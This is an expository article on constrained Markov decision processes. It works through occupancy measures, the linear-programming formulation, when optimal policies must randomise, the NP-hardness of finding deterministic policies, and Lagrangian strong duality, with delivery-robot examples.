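# Constrained Markov decision processes: maximising reward subject to an expected-utility floor, Slater's condition and safe reinforcement learning

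## Background: decision processes, policies and expected totals

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions when what happens next depends partly on chance. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s, and ecologists, economists and researchers who train machines by trial and error use it today. In the ordinary version, the agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, often a measure of how safely the agent behaves, whose expected total must not fall below a set floor. The constrained version builds on the ordinary one, so this section begins with the ordinary one.

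### The parts of a decision process

*12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a delivery robot that chooses once between two routes to the mail room. On the short route, it has an accident with probability 0.2, because it may slip off course and fall down the stairs. The long route reduces that probability to 0.01 but is much slower. Suppose instead that a robot makes one delivery after another. For each delivery, the fast route earns a reward of 1 and breaks the robot with probability 1/4 (the delivery counts either way). The careful route earns only 0.4 but never breaks the robot. A broken robot stays broken and earns nothing more.

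This small story already has all the parts of a Markov decision process:

- a set S of states: here, working and broken;
- a set A of actions: a working robot can go fast or go carefully, and a broken one can only wait;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s: from working, the fast route leads to working with probability 3/4 and to broken with probability 1/4;
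- a reward r(s, a) for each pair of state and action;
- a starting distribution ρ, the probability of beginning in each state: this robot always begins in working order;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less: here 0.8.

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same letters and assumes that S and A are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. These assumptions hold for the robot.

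The process is called "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, because the chances of the next state under P depend only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it looks, since the state can include whatever matters about the past. If old batteries made accidents more likely, the state would include the battery's age.

### Policies

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general definition, which RL Theory's *2. The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, adopts, the rule may look at the entire history of states and actions so far, and it returns a probability for each action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. Some writers call it memoryless. A deterministic policy always picks one particular action, while a stochastic policy may leave the choice to chance. The two distinctions are separate: a stationary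 policy can be deterministic or stochastic. (Usage varies. Some textbooks reserve "stationary policy" for a rule that names a single action in each state, but work on constrained problems needs the wider sense.)

The robot has two deterministic stationary policies, always fast and always careful. Each stochastic stationary policy is defined by a number p between 0 and 1, the probability of taking the fast route on each delivery. The robot can also follow a policy with memory, in which it tosses a coin before the first delivery, takes the fast route on heads and the careful one on tails, and repeats that route on every later delivery. This policy needs memory because the route on the tenth delivery, for example, depends on the route taken on the first.

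A finite process has a finite number of deterministic stationary policies, but that number can be very large. *12.5 Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes a grid of 100 squares on which a robot can try to move in four directions. This gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, such policies.

### Discounting and value

Comparing policies requires a single number for each. The sum of all rewards can be infinite if the process never ends, and then a robot that earns 1 at every step scores the same as one that earns 100. The average reward per step stays finite, but it is unaffected by the rewards in any finite stretch of steps. As Poole and Mackworth point out, a reward of 1,000,000 followed by an endless run of 1s has the same average as a 0 followed by the same run.

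The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ before adding. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total,

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where E averages over the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the random transitions. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, V cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. That sum satisfies S = 1 + γS, so S = 1/(1−γ). Every value therefore lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.8 the ceiling is 5, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100.

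The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after each step. A reward at step t then arrives with probability γᵗ, because the process must first survive t times. The expected undiscounted total in this stopping process therefore equals the expected discounted total in the endless one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T has an expected lifetime of about T steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the reward at the present step counts.

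The always-careful policy earns 0.4 at every step, so its value is V = 0.4 × 5 = 2. The always-fast policy earns 1 now, and with probability 3/4 the robot is in the same position one step later, so V = 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × V, which gives V = 2.5. The always-fast policy therefore has the higher expected discounted reward, although it wrecks the robot after four deliveries on average.

The same reasoning with a general p gives V = (2 + 3p)/(1 + p), so a robot that tosses a fair coin before every delivery (p = 1/2) has a value of about 2.33. This is above 2.25, the midpoint of 2 and 2.5, because value is a curved function of the policy's probabilities. With many states, the average of two policies can be worse than both, and a hill-climbing search cannot rely on the function having a simple shape. Another way of describing a policy removes the curvature.

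### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure ν of a policy records how much of its discounted time it spends on each pair of state and action:

ν(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1−γ scales the entries so that they add up to 1, which makes them shares. Some texts, such as RL Theory, leave the factor out, so their entries add up to 1/(1−γ). In the survival reading, ν(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and taking action a when the process stops.

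Value follows from these shares directly. Write the expected reward at step t as a sum over pairs, then collect the terms that belong to each pair:

(1−γ)V = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍s,a₎ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

= Σ₍s,a₎ ν(s, a) r(s, a).

The second line is linear in ν because it multiplies each share by its reward and adds the results. If we replace r with any other function of state and action, the same formula, with the same ν, gives that function's expected discounted total.

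For the robot, four policies come out as follows.

| Policy | Share: working, fast | Share: working, careful | Share: broken | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always fast | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Coin before every delivery | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 |
| One coin at the start, then the same route for ever | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.25 |

The last row is exactly halfway between the first two, in its shares and in its value.

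Not every list of shares is possible. A robot cannot spend all its time on the fast route, because the fast route breaks it. What the dynamics permit is a matter of bookkeeping. The discounted time in a state s′ must equal the part that comes from starting there plus the part that comes from arriving there later:

Σₐ ν(s′, a) = (1−γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ₍s,a₎ P(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a), for every state s′.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these the Bellman flow equations. A ν with no negative shares satisfies them if and only if it is the occupancy measure of some policy. Because the equations are linear, the set of occupancy measures is convex, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. The set is a polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners.

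If x is the robot's fast share and y is its careful share, the equation for the working state is x + y = 0.2 + 0.8(0.75x + y), which simplifies to 2x + y = 1. By the equation for the broken state, the broken share equals x. So all of the robot's possible occupancy measures lie on a line segment from "always careful" (x = 0, y = 1) to "always fast" (x = 1/2, y = 0).

Dividing each share by the total for its state turns a point of this set back into a policy. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the formula as π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σₐ ν(s, a). The resulting policy is stationary and has occupancy measure ν, even if ν came from a policy with memory. Szepesvári (2020) proves this in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The proof computes the stationary policy π′ from the ν of an arbitrary policy and substitutes π′ into the flow equations, which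 become a linear system for the total share of each state. This system has only one solution, and ν and the occupancy measure of π′ both give solutions, so the two measures are equal.

The robot that tosses one coin at the start has shares of 1/4 fast and 1/2 careful, so the matching stationary policy goes fast with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. This is less than 1/2 because the one-coin robots that always go fast soon break, so most of those still working at a typical moment are careful. The memoryless robot with p = 1/3 has the same expected total reward, 2.25, and the same expected total of any other quantity that depends on state and action. The match depends on the starting distribution and covers only expected totals. It does not preserve the pattern of behaviour within a single lifetime, since a one-coin robot either takes no risks at all or goes fast at every step, while the memoryless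 robot chooses afresh each time.

### The best policy without a constraint

An unconstrained process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, already credits Ronald Howard with solving the discounted problem. Such a policy exists because value is a linear function of ν, so it reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner, and the corners "are the deterministic policies" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). On the robot's segment, (1−γ)V is x + 0.4y, or 0.4 + 0.2x, which is largest at x = 1/2, where the robot always goes fast.

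A second proof, in the RL Theory notes, works state by state and gives a slightly stronger result. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can reach from state s. A policy is greedy if, in every state, it picks an action that maximises the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. Acting greedily for one step and optimally afterwards still achieves V*, and repeating the argument shows the same for any number n of greedy steps. The value remaining after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so a policy that is always greedy achieves V* from every state. If actions tie, the policy can pick any of them, so it never needs to randomise. For a working robot, V* is 2.5. The fast route gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 2.5 = 2.5 and the careful route gives 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.4, so the greedy policy takes the fast route.

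A single policy is also best from every starting state. The robot example has only one state with a real choice, so it cannot illustrate this well, but Poole and Mackworth have an example with two. Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax. Partying is always more fun on the day, but it makes Sam more likely to fall ill or stay ill, and being ill is miserable. With γ = 0.8, the best policy is to party when healthy (a value of 35.71, against 35.10 for relaxing) and relax when sick (23.81, against 22.0 for partying). This policy is best whichever state Sam starts in, and it requires no randomisation.

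A floor on a second expected total breaks this guarantee. The floor can cut through the polytope between corners, and the best policy that meets it may then have to randomise.

All of these calculations use known transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know them and has to learn how to behave by acting and observing what follows. A robot in that position would have to take the fast route to discover that it breaks one robot in four.

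## Maximising reward subject to an expected-utility floor

A constrained Markov decision process has all the parts of an ordinary one and two more. The agent receives a second number at each step, the utility g(s, a), and the expected discounted total of that utility must reach a floor b. Ding and colleagues state the problem as follows:

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_g(π) ≥ b.

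V_r(π) is the value from the previous section, and V_g(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ g(sₜ, aₜ) ] is the same total with utility in place of reward. Both use the same discount factor γ and starting distribution ρ. A policy is feasible if it satisfies the inequality, and an optimal policy is a feasible policy with the highest V_r.

Reward and utility both lie between 0 and 1 at every step, so V_g lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Every policy meets a floor of zero, and no policy meets a floor above 1/(1−γ), so Ding and colleagues take the floor b from (0, 1/(1−γ)]. A floor in this range can still be unattainable, because the transition probabilities can limit how much utility any policy collects.

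Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section receives a utility of 1 for each step it begins working and 0 for each step it begins broken. V_g is then the expected discounted number of working steps, which is at most 5. The always-careful policy has V_g = 5 and the always-fast policy has V_g = 2.5. A floor of b = 4 therefore rules out the always-fast policy, which was the best policy without a constraint.

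### Floors and budgets

Much of the literature states the constraint as an upper limit on expected cost rather than a floor on expected utility. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. The cost c(s, a) measures something unwanted, such as entering an unsafe state, and its expected discounted total may not exceed a limit d.

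To turn a floor into a budget, let c = 1 − g. A constant 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), so

V_c(π) = 1/(1−γ) − V_g(π),

and V_g(π) ≥ b holds exactly when V_c(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) − b. The robot's floor of 4 working steps out of 5 is the same constraint as a budget of 1 discounted step spent broken. A high floor corresponds to a tight budget.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removes the explicit threshold by subtracting (1−γ)b from the utility at every step. The discounted sum of these deductions is b, so the constraint becomes that the discounted sum of the shifted utility is at least 0. All three forms have the same feasible policies and the same optimum.

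### Several floors, finite horizons and averages

A problem can have several utilities g₁, …, gₙ, each with its own floor. The objective stays the same, and a policy is feasible only if it meets all n floors. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of autonomous-car software that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

In the finite-horizon version, the process stops after a fixed number of steps H, and the totals are undiscounted sums. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studies this version with a cost budget and gives the example of finding the fastest route on which a self-driving car will not run out of fuel. Finite-horizon policies generally need to depend on the time step as well as the state, since the best action with one step left may differ from the best action with fifty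 left.

The average-reward version replaces each total with a long-run average per step. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, argue that it suits computers and communication networks, which perform so many operations in a short time that discounting over their useful life is negligible.

With long-run average rewards, unlike discounted totals, it is possible that no stationary policy is optimal. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) gives an example in which the agent earns a reward of 1 per step in state 2, which it can never leave, and nothing elsewhere. The long-run share of time in state 2 must not exceed 1/2. With probability 9/16 the process starts in state 3, where the agent can stay or move to state 2. With probability 7/16 it starts in state 2 or in state 1, from which the agent can reach state 2 in one step. The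 best policy moves out of state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never afterwards, which brings the share to 7/16 + 1/16 = 1/2. If the agent instead moves with the same positive probability at every step, it eventually reaches state 2 in every run, and the share becomes 1. The best stationary policy therefore stays in state 3 forever and earns an average reward of 7/16.

Discounted problems always have a stationary optimal policy, as Kallenberg notes, because any policy with memory has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure and therefore the same V_r and V_g.

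### From operations research to reinforcement learning

Operations researchers studied constrained problems decades before anyone used them to train machines, mostly in the average-reward version. Kallenberg traces the linear-programming approach to 1960, when D'Epenoux applied it to ordinary discounted processes and De Ghellinck and Manne applied it to average-reward ones. Kallenberg traces the work on constraints to chapter 7 of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. A typical use was inventory management, where a firm wants to minimise total costs while keeping shortages below a given number.

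*Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for average costs that also handles processes with several separate groups of states, each impossible to leave once entered. Earlier solutions had excluded such processes. By the 1980s, applications included computer systems, and Beutler and Ross mention limits on how often a system may crash.

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought the theory together, and nearly every later paper cites it. Its examples come largely from telecommunications, where a single controller must balance throughput against delays and lost messages. Kushwaha and colleagues call this formulation the prevalent one in safe reinforcement learning today. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pose the same problem, maximising reward subject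 to a utility floor b, for processes with a continuum of states.

### The linear program

Both V_r and V_g are linear in the occupancy measure ν, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ₍s,a₎ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ₍s,a₎ ν(s, a) g(s, a) ≥ (1−γ)b;
- Σₐ ν(s′, a) = (1−γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ₍s,a₎ P(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a), for every state s′;
- ν(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a.

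The first line is the floor. The second and third lines are the flow equations and sign conditions from the previous section, which ensure that some policy has the occupancy measure ν. Because the shares in ν add up to 1, the sum of utilities weighted by ν is (1−γ)V_g, so the floor must also be multiplied by 1−γ. This factor is easy to omit. Kushwaha and colleagues include it in their shares but not in the limits of their linear program, which at γ = 0.99 would make every budget 100 times too large.

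The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, one equation for each state, and the floor constraint. Standard methods solve such programs in polynomial time. Dividing each share by the total for its state turns the solution back into a policy, as before. If a state's total is zero, the policy never reaches that state, so it can take any action there.

For the robot, with fast share x and careful share y, the flow equations again give 2x + y = 1 and a broken share of x. The robot works for a share 1 − x of its discounted time, so the floor of 4 becomes 1 − x ≥ 0.2 × 4, or x ≤ 1/5. The objective x + 0.4y = 0.4 + 0.2x increases with x, so the optimum is x = 1/5 and y = 3/5. The optimal policy therefore takes the fast route with probability x/(x + y) = 1/4. Its expected reward is V_r = 5 × 0.44 = 2.2, compared with 2 for always going carefully and 2.5 for always going fast.

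### A worked example with one state

The effect of a floor is easiest to see with a single state, where the agent's actions never change its situation. Let the discount factor be γ = 0.9, and let there be two actions. "Fast" gives r = 1 and g = 0, and "careful" gives r = 0.4 and g = 1. The floor is b = 6, out of a possible 1/(1−γ) = 10.

If the agent chooses careful with probability p at each step, its expected utility per step is p and its expected reward per step is (1−p) + 0.4p = 1 − 0.6p. Multiplying by 10 gives

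V_g = 10p and V_r = 10 − 6p.

The floor requires 10p ≥ 6, so p must be at least 0.6. Reward falls as p rises, so the agent should be careful only as often as the floor requires, which makes p = 0.6 optimal. The linear program gives the same answer. With a single state, the flow equation reduces to the condition that the two shares add up to 1, and the floor requires the careful share to be at least 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The objective increases with the fast share, so the optimal careful share is 0.6.

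| Policy | V_r | V_g | Meets b = 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0 | no |
| Careful with probability 0.5 | 7 | 5 | no |
| Careful with probability 0.6 | 6.4 | 6 | yes |
| Always careful | 4 | 10 | yes |

There are two deterministic stationary policies, and only "always careful" is feasible. It earns a reward of 4, while the randomised policy earns 6.4. "Always careful" earns less because it gives up reward to exceed the utility floor by 4 units.

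For any floor b between 0 and 10, the best policy has p = b/10 and earns 10 − 0.6b, so raising the floor by one unit lowers the reward by 0.6 (the next section derives this rate as the Lagrange multiplier). If the floor rises from 0 to 0.1, the highest achievable reward falls from 10 to 9.94 with randomised policies, but from 10 to 4 with deterministic stationary policies, which cannot adjust gradually.

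### How much randomness the optimum needs

When a floor cuts the polytope of occupancy measures, it creates new corners partway along the old edges. The best remaining point may be one of these new corners, which, unlike the old ones, need not correspond to deterministic policies.

Some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and there it chooses between two actions. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints other than the sign conditions. Here there are |S| flow equations, where |S| is the number of states, and one floor, so at most |S| + 1 shares are positive. Each state that the policy visits needs at least one positive share, for the action taken there, and states that it never visits drop out together with their equations. This leaves at most one extra positive share, so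 at most one state can have two.

With n floors, the same count gives at most n extra actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves this for discounted processes with countably many states, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run averages when every deterministic policy settles into a single group of states. A robot with a million states and one safety floor therefore needs to randomise its action in at most one state.

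An edge of the polytope joins two deterministic policies, so a mixture policy can also reach the optimum. It picks one of the two at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. For the delivery robot, the mixture is "always fast" with probability 0.4 and "always careful" with probability 0.6, which gives V_r = 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2 and V_g = 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. The memoryless robot that goes fast with probability 1/4 has the same totals. For long-run averages, Beutler and Ross show that the optimum is either a single deterministic policy or one that tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between two deterministic policies.

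Randomising helps because expected totals average over the policy's random choices. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives an example with two costs in which one randomised policy keeps both at γ/(2(1−γ)), which no deterministic policy can do. Randomising no longer helps when the constraint must hold at every step, whatever happens. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that a policy mixing a safe action with an unsafe one then still violates the constraint whenever it picks the unsafe action.

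### The best policy depends on where the process starts

Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, a constrained one may have no policy that is best from every starting state, even among randomised policies. Szepesvári shows this with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay, with reward and utility both 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a utility of −1. In the right state it can only stay, with reward and utility both 1. The floor is 0. (Replacing g with (g + 1)/2 and the floor with 1/2 would bring the utilities into the usual range.) Setting γ = 0 keeps the arithmetic short, because only the first step then counts.

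Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. Then

V_r = β(1−p) + (1−β) and V_g = −β(1−p) + (1−β).

The floor V_g ≥ 0 requires β(1−p) ≤ 1−β, which rearranges to p ≥ (2β−1)/β. Reward falls as p rises, so for β above 1/2 the optimum is

p* = (2β−1)/β,

and for β up to 1/2 it is p* = 0.

| Probability β of starting on the left | Best probability p* of staying | V_r at the optimum |
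|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starts on the right yield more utility than the floor requires, which lets the policy make moves from the left that raise reward but lower utility. The more often the process starts on the right, the more the policy can use such moves. An agent that starts on the left must therefore act according to how likely it was to start elsewhere, even though that probability no longer affects what can happen to it. This is correct for a constraint on the average over all starts, but it is a strange instruction to give an individual machine.

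The example also shows how much reward an agent can lose by using only deterministic policies. At β = 0.51, the best policy stays with probability about 0.04 and earns 0.98. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays and earns 0.49, the lowest reward any policy can earn here.

This dependence rules out the usual method of solving decision processes, which works state by state. That method relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that whatever the first decisions were, the rest of an optimal policy must itself be optimal from the state reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that with constraints on long-run averages, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. The linear program avoids the difficulty because it treats all states at once and includes ρ in its equations.

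### Deterministic policies are hard to find

Ruling out randomness makes the problem harder. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in a given state, and linear programming cannot impose that condition. Eugene Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would also solve a large family of difficult problems for which no such method is known.

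The proof uses one member of that family, the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given a set of points joined by one-way arrows, is there a round trip along the arrows that visits every point exactly once? Szepesvári's version of the construction turns the map into a decision process in three steps:

1. Each of the N points becomes a state, and each arrow leaving a point becomes an action that leads with certainty to the point at its head.
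2. The process starts at a chosen point s₀. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it leaves s₀ and 0 at every other step.
3. A deterministic stationary policy always leaves a point by the same arrow. It therefore either never returns to s₀, in which case V_g = 1, or returns every m steps without repeating a point in between, in which case V_g = 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1−γᵐ).

A policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when m = N, and so exactly when V_g = 1/(1−γᴺ). With γ = 1/2 and four points, V_g is 16/15 for a Hamiltonian cycle, 8/7 for a loop of three points and 4/3 for a loop of two. Only policies that follow a Hamiltonian cycle satisfy both V_g ≥ 1/(1−γᴺ) and V_g ≤ 1/(1−γᴺ). An algorithm that determines whether any deterministic stationary policy meets both constraints would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

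This argument for the hardness of feasibility needs both constraints. With a single floor, we can easily check feasibility by solving the ordinary decision process with g as the reward and seeing whether the best V_g reaches b. A deterministic policy can attain this maximum, but finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still hard. Suppose we keep only the floor V_g ≥ 1/(1−γᴺ) in the same construction and set the reward to r = 1 − g. The floor rules out policies that never return to s₀, and longer loops earn more reward, so the best policy makes a full tour whenever one exists.

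Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach the target value by averaging quick returns with slow ones, without making a full tour. Feinberg also showed that feasibility is NP-hard even for randomised policies if the constraints use many different discount factors.

Since exact solutions are intractable, McMahan approximates them in the finite-horizon version. The method swaps the objective and the constraint, so the agent minimises its cost while earning at least a required reward. The required reward becomes part of the state, and with each action the agent also chooses how much reward to require from every possible next state. Rounding these requirements keeps their number manageable. It can reduce the reward but does not push the policy over budget, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy demanded. McMahan notes that the question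 had been open for nearly 25 years. These deterministic policies may use memory, which makes them more flexible than the stationary ones in the Hamiltonian construction.

### The complaint against randomised behaviour

A randomised policy can earn extra reward, but Szepesvári observes that it is often hard to persuade people to accept randomisation. A company that randomises what each visitor to its website sees will struggle to explain or justify any particular result. Recording the random seeds makes the behaviour reproducible, but it does not give the visitor a reason for the result. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. According to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022), people in medical decision-making may prefer a deterministic policy even when it is worse on average.

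How much reward a deterministic policy loses compared with a randomised one depends on the problem. The same 2022 paper measured the loss on standard test problems in which the agent can't observe the state directly and must act on its beliefs about it. On one of these, rocksample, the deterministic policy came within 1% of the randomised policy's reward for at least 80% of starting beliefs. On problems with an exploratory action, deterministic policies did well over a finite horizon, where they can assign exploration to particular steps, but poorly over an infinite one. In the fast/careful example, the loss is 2.4 out of 6.4.

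*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses another option, training with randomness and removing it afterwards. Its results assume that the expected totals change smoothly with the policy's parameters, as they might for a steering angle. They give no guarantee when the choice is between two separate actions. For example, with a floor of 4, the fast/careful agent should be careful with probability 0.4. If it always takes its more likely action, fast, V_g falls from 4 to 0.

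Memory is a better remedy. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that some optimal policy follows a fixed deterministic rule after a certain step. For the fast/careful agent with b = 6, one such policy is careful for the first eight steps, careful with probability about 0.71 on the ninth, and fast from then on. It earns the full 6.4 with a single random choice. A deterministic policy that counts steps and is careful for exactly the first nine has V_g ≈ 6.13 and V_r ≈ 6.32, so its reward is only 0.08 lower. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that a fixed rotation is optimal when there is a single constraint, so no randomisation is needed. An agent that must be careful 60% of the time can repeat three careful steps and two fast ones.

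Such schedules answer the objection to randomisation, but they can be just as hard to defend. The nine-step agent is careful only in its early steps, when discounting gives utility the most weight. From step ten onwards it is never careful, yet it still satisfies the constraint.

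## The Lagrange multiplier, and why a weighted reward is not the same as a constraint

The linear program solves a constrained problem exactly, but it needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. Another method drops the floor and adds weighted utility to the reward, which leaves an ordinary decision process that many good algorithms can solve. With the right weight, this method gives the value of the best policy that meets the floor and the rate at which that value falls as the floor rises, but it often fails to give the policy itself.

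### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(V_g(π) − b),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. A policy loses λ for each unit of utility by which it misses the floor, and gains λ for each unit by which it exceeds the floor.

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy misses the floor, the adversary can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the floor, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = V_r. The agent's best policy against this adversary therefore solves the constrained problem.

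The dual function reverses the order, so that the weight comes first and the agent responds to it:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Both values are discounted sums, so L(π, λ) is the value of π under the combined reward r + λg, minus the constant λb. Calculating D(λ) for a single λ therefore means solving one ordinary decision process.

For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least as high as the best reward under the constraint. This fact is called weak duality, and its proof takes two lines. For any feasible policy π,

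V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π) + λ(V_g(π) − b), because λ and V_g(π) − b are both at least 0,

≤ D(λ), because D(λ) is the maximum over all policies.

In the one-state example with the actions "fast" and "careful", V_r = 10 − 6p, V_g = 10p and b = 6, where p is the probability of being careful. The Lagrangian is

L = 10 − 6p + λ(10p − 6) = 10 − 6λ + (10λ − 6)p.

If λ is below 0.6, the best choice is p = 0, and D(λ) = 10 − 6λ. If λ is above 0.6, the best choice is p = 1, and D(λ) = 4 + 4λ. The dual function is therefore V-shaped, with a minimum of 6.4 at λ = 0.6. This minimum equals the reward of the best feasible policy, a property called strong duality. A minimising weight is written λ*.

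### Why strong duality holds

Strong duality is a familiar property of convex problems, in which the feasible set contains every average of its members and the objective is concave. The constrained problem is not convex in the policy, as Ding and colleagues prove with a small process in which neither condition holds.

The set of feasible policies can fail to be convex in the action probabilities. For example, a robot turns right at one junction with probability p, and reaches a second junction only if it does. At the second junction it turns right with probability q, which makes it crash, so its overall crash probability is pq. The policy with p = 1 and q = 0 and the policy with p = 0 and q = 1 never crash. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = 1/2, a policy that crashes one time in four. Under a crash limit of 10%, this average is infeasible even though both original policies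 are feasible.

A mixture policy avoids the problem, because a robot that tosses a coin at the start and then follows one of the two safe policies never crashes. Mixing policies this way averages their occupancy measures, and the constrained problem is linear in those measures. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex after a nonlinear but invertible change of variables.

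The proof of strong duality has two steps. Let P(b) be the highest reward that any policy can earn under floor b. Take two floors b₁ and b₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂, and a number μ between 0 and 1. Some policy has the occupancy measure μν₁ + (1−μ)ν₂. Its utility is at least μb₁ + (1−μ)b₂, and its reward is μP(b₁) + (1−μ)P(b₂). The best policy for the averaged floor earns at least this much, so

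P(μb₁ + (1−μ)b₂) ≥ μP(b₁) + (1−μ)P(b₂).

This means that P is concave: its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points.

At any point inside its range, a concave function has a straight line that touches its graph there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let −λ* be the slope of this line at b. A higher floor only rules out policies, so P never rises with the floor, and λ* is at least 0. For every floor b′,

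P(b′) ≤ P(b) − λ*(b′ − b).

Now take any policy π and set b′ = V_g(π). The policy meets this floor, so V_r(π) ≤ P(b′), and therefore

V_r(π) + λ*(V_g(π) − b) ≤ P(b).

The left side is L(π, λ*). Since π was arbitrary, D(λ*) ≤ P(b), and weak duality gives the opposite inequality. The touching line must exist if some policy exceeds the floor. This requirement is Slater's condition, which the next section covers.

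Ding and colleagues call the result standard and credit it to Altman's book and a later paper, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). The 2019 proof also relies on the concavity of P. It covers any number of floors and allows continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles.

### Restricted policy classes

The proof needs a policy for every average of two occupancy measures, and a restricted class of policies may not contain one. Suppose the fast/careful agent can use only its two deterministic policies. For each multiplier, one of these two policies still maximises the Lagrangian, so the dual function is unchanged and its minimum is still 6.4. But the best feasible deterministic policy earns only 4. The difference of 2.4 is called a duality gap.

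Neural networks also form a restricted class, and Paternain and colleagues prove that the loss is small if the class is rich enough. Suppose that for every policy, the class contains another whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in any state. Small differences in behaviour also change which states the agent reaches later. With rewards and utilities between 0 and 1, the values of the two policies differ by at most δ = ε/(1−γ)². (The printed theorem has ε/(1−γ), which is correct for the scaled values (1−γ)V.)

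We can bound the loss using the best unrestricted policy for the slightly higher floor b + δ. The class contains a policy close to it, which still meets b and earns at most δ less. By concavity, raising the floor by δ lowers the best unrestricted reward by at most λδ, where λ is the optimal multiplier at the higher floor. The best policy in the class therefore earns at least P(b) − (1 + λ)δ, and the minimum of the class's dual function lies between that bound and P(b). With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.6 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.16.

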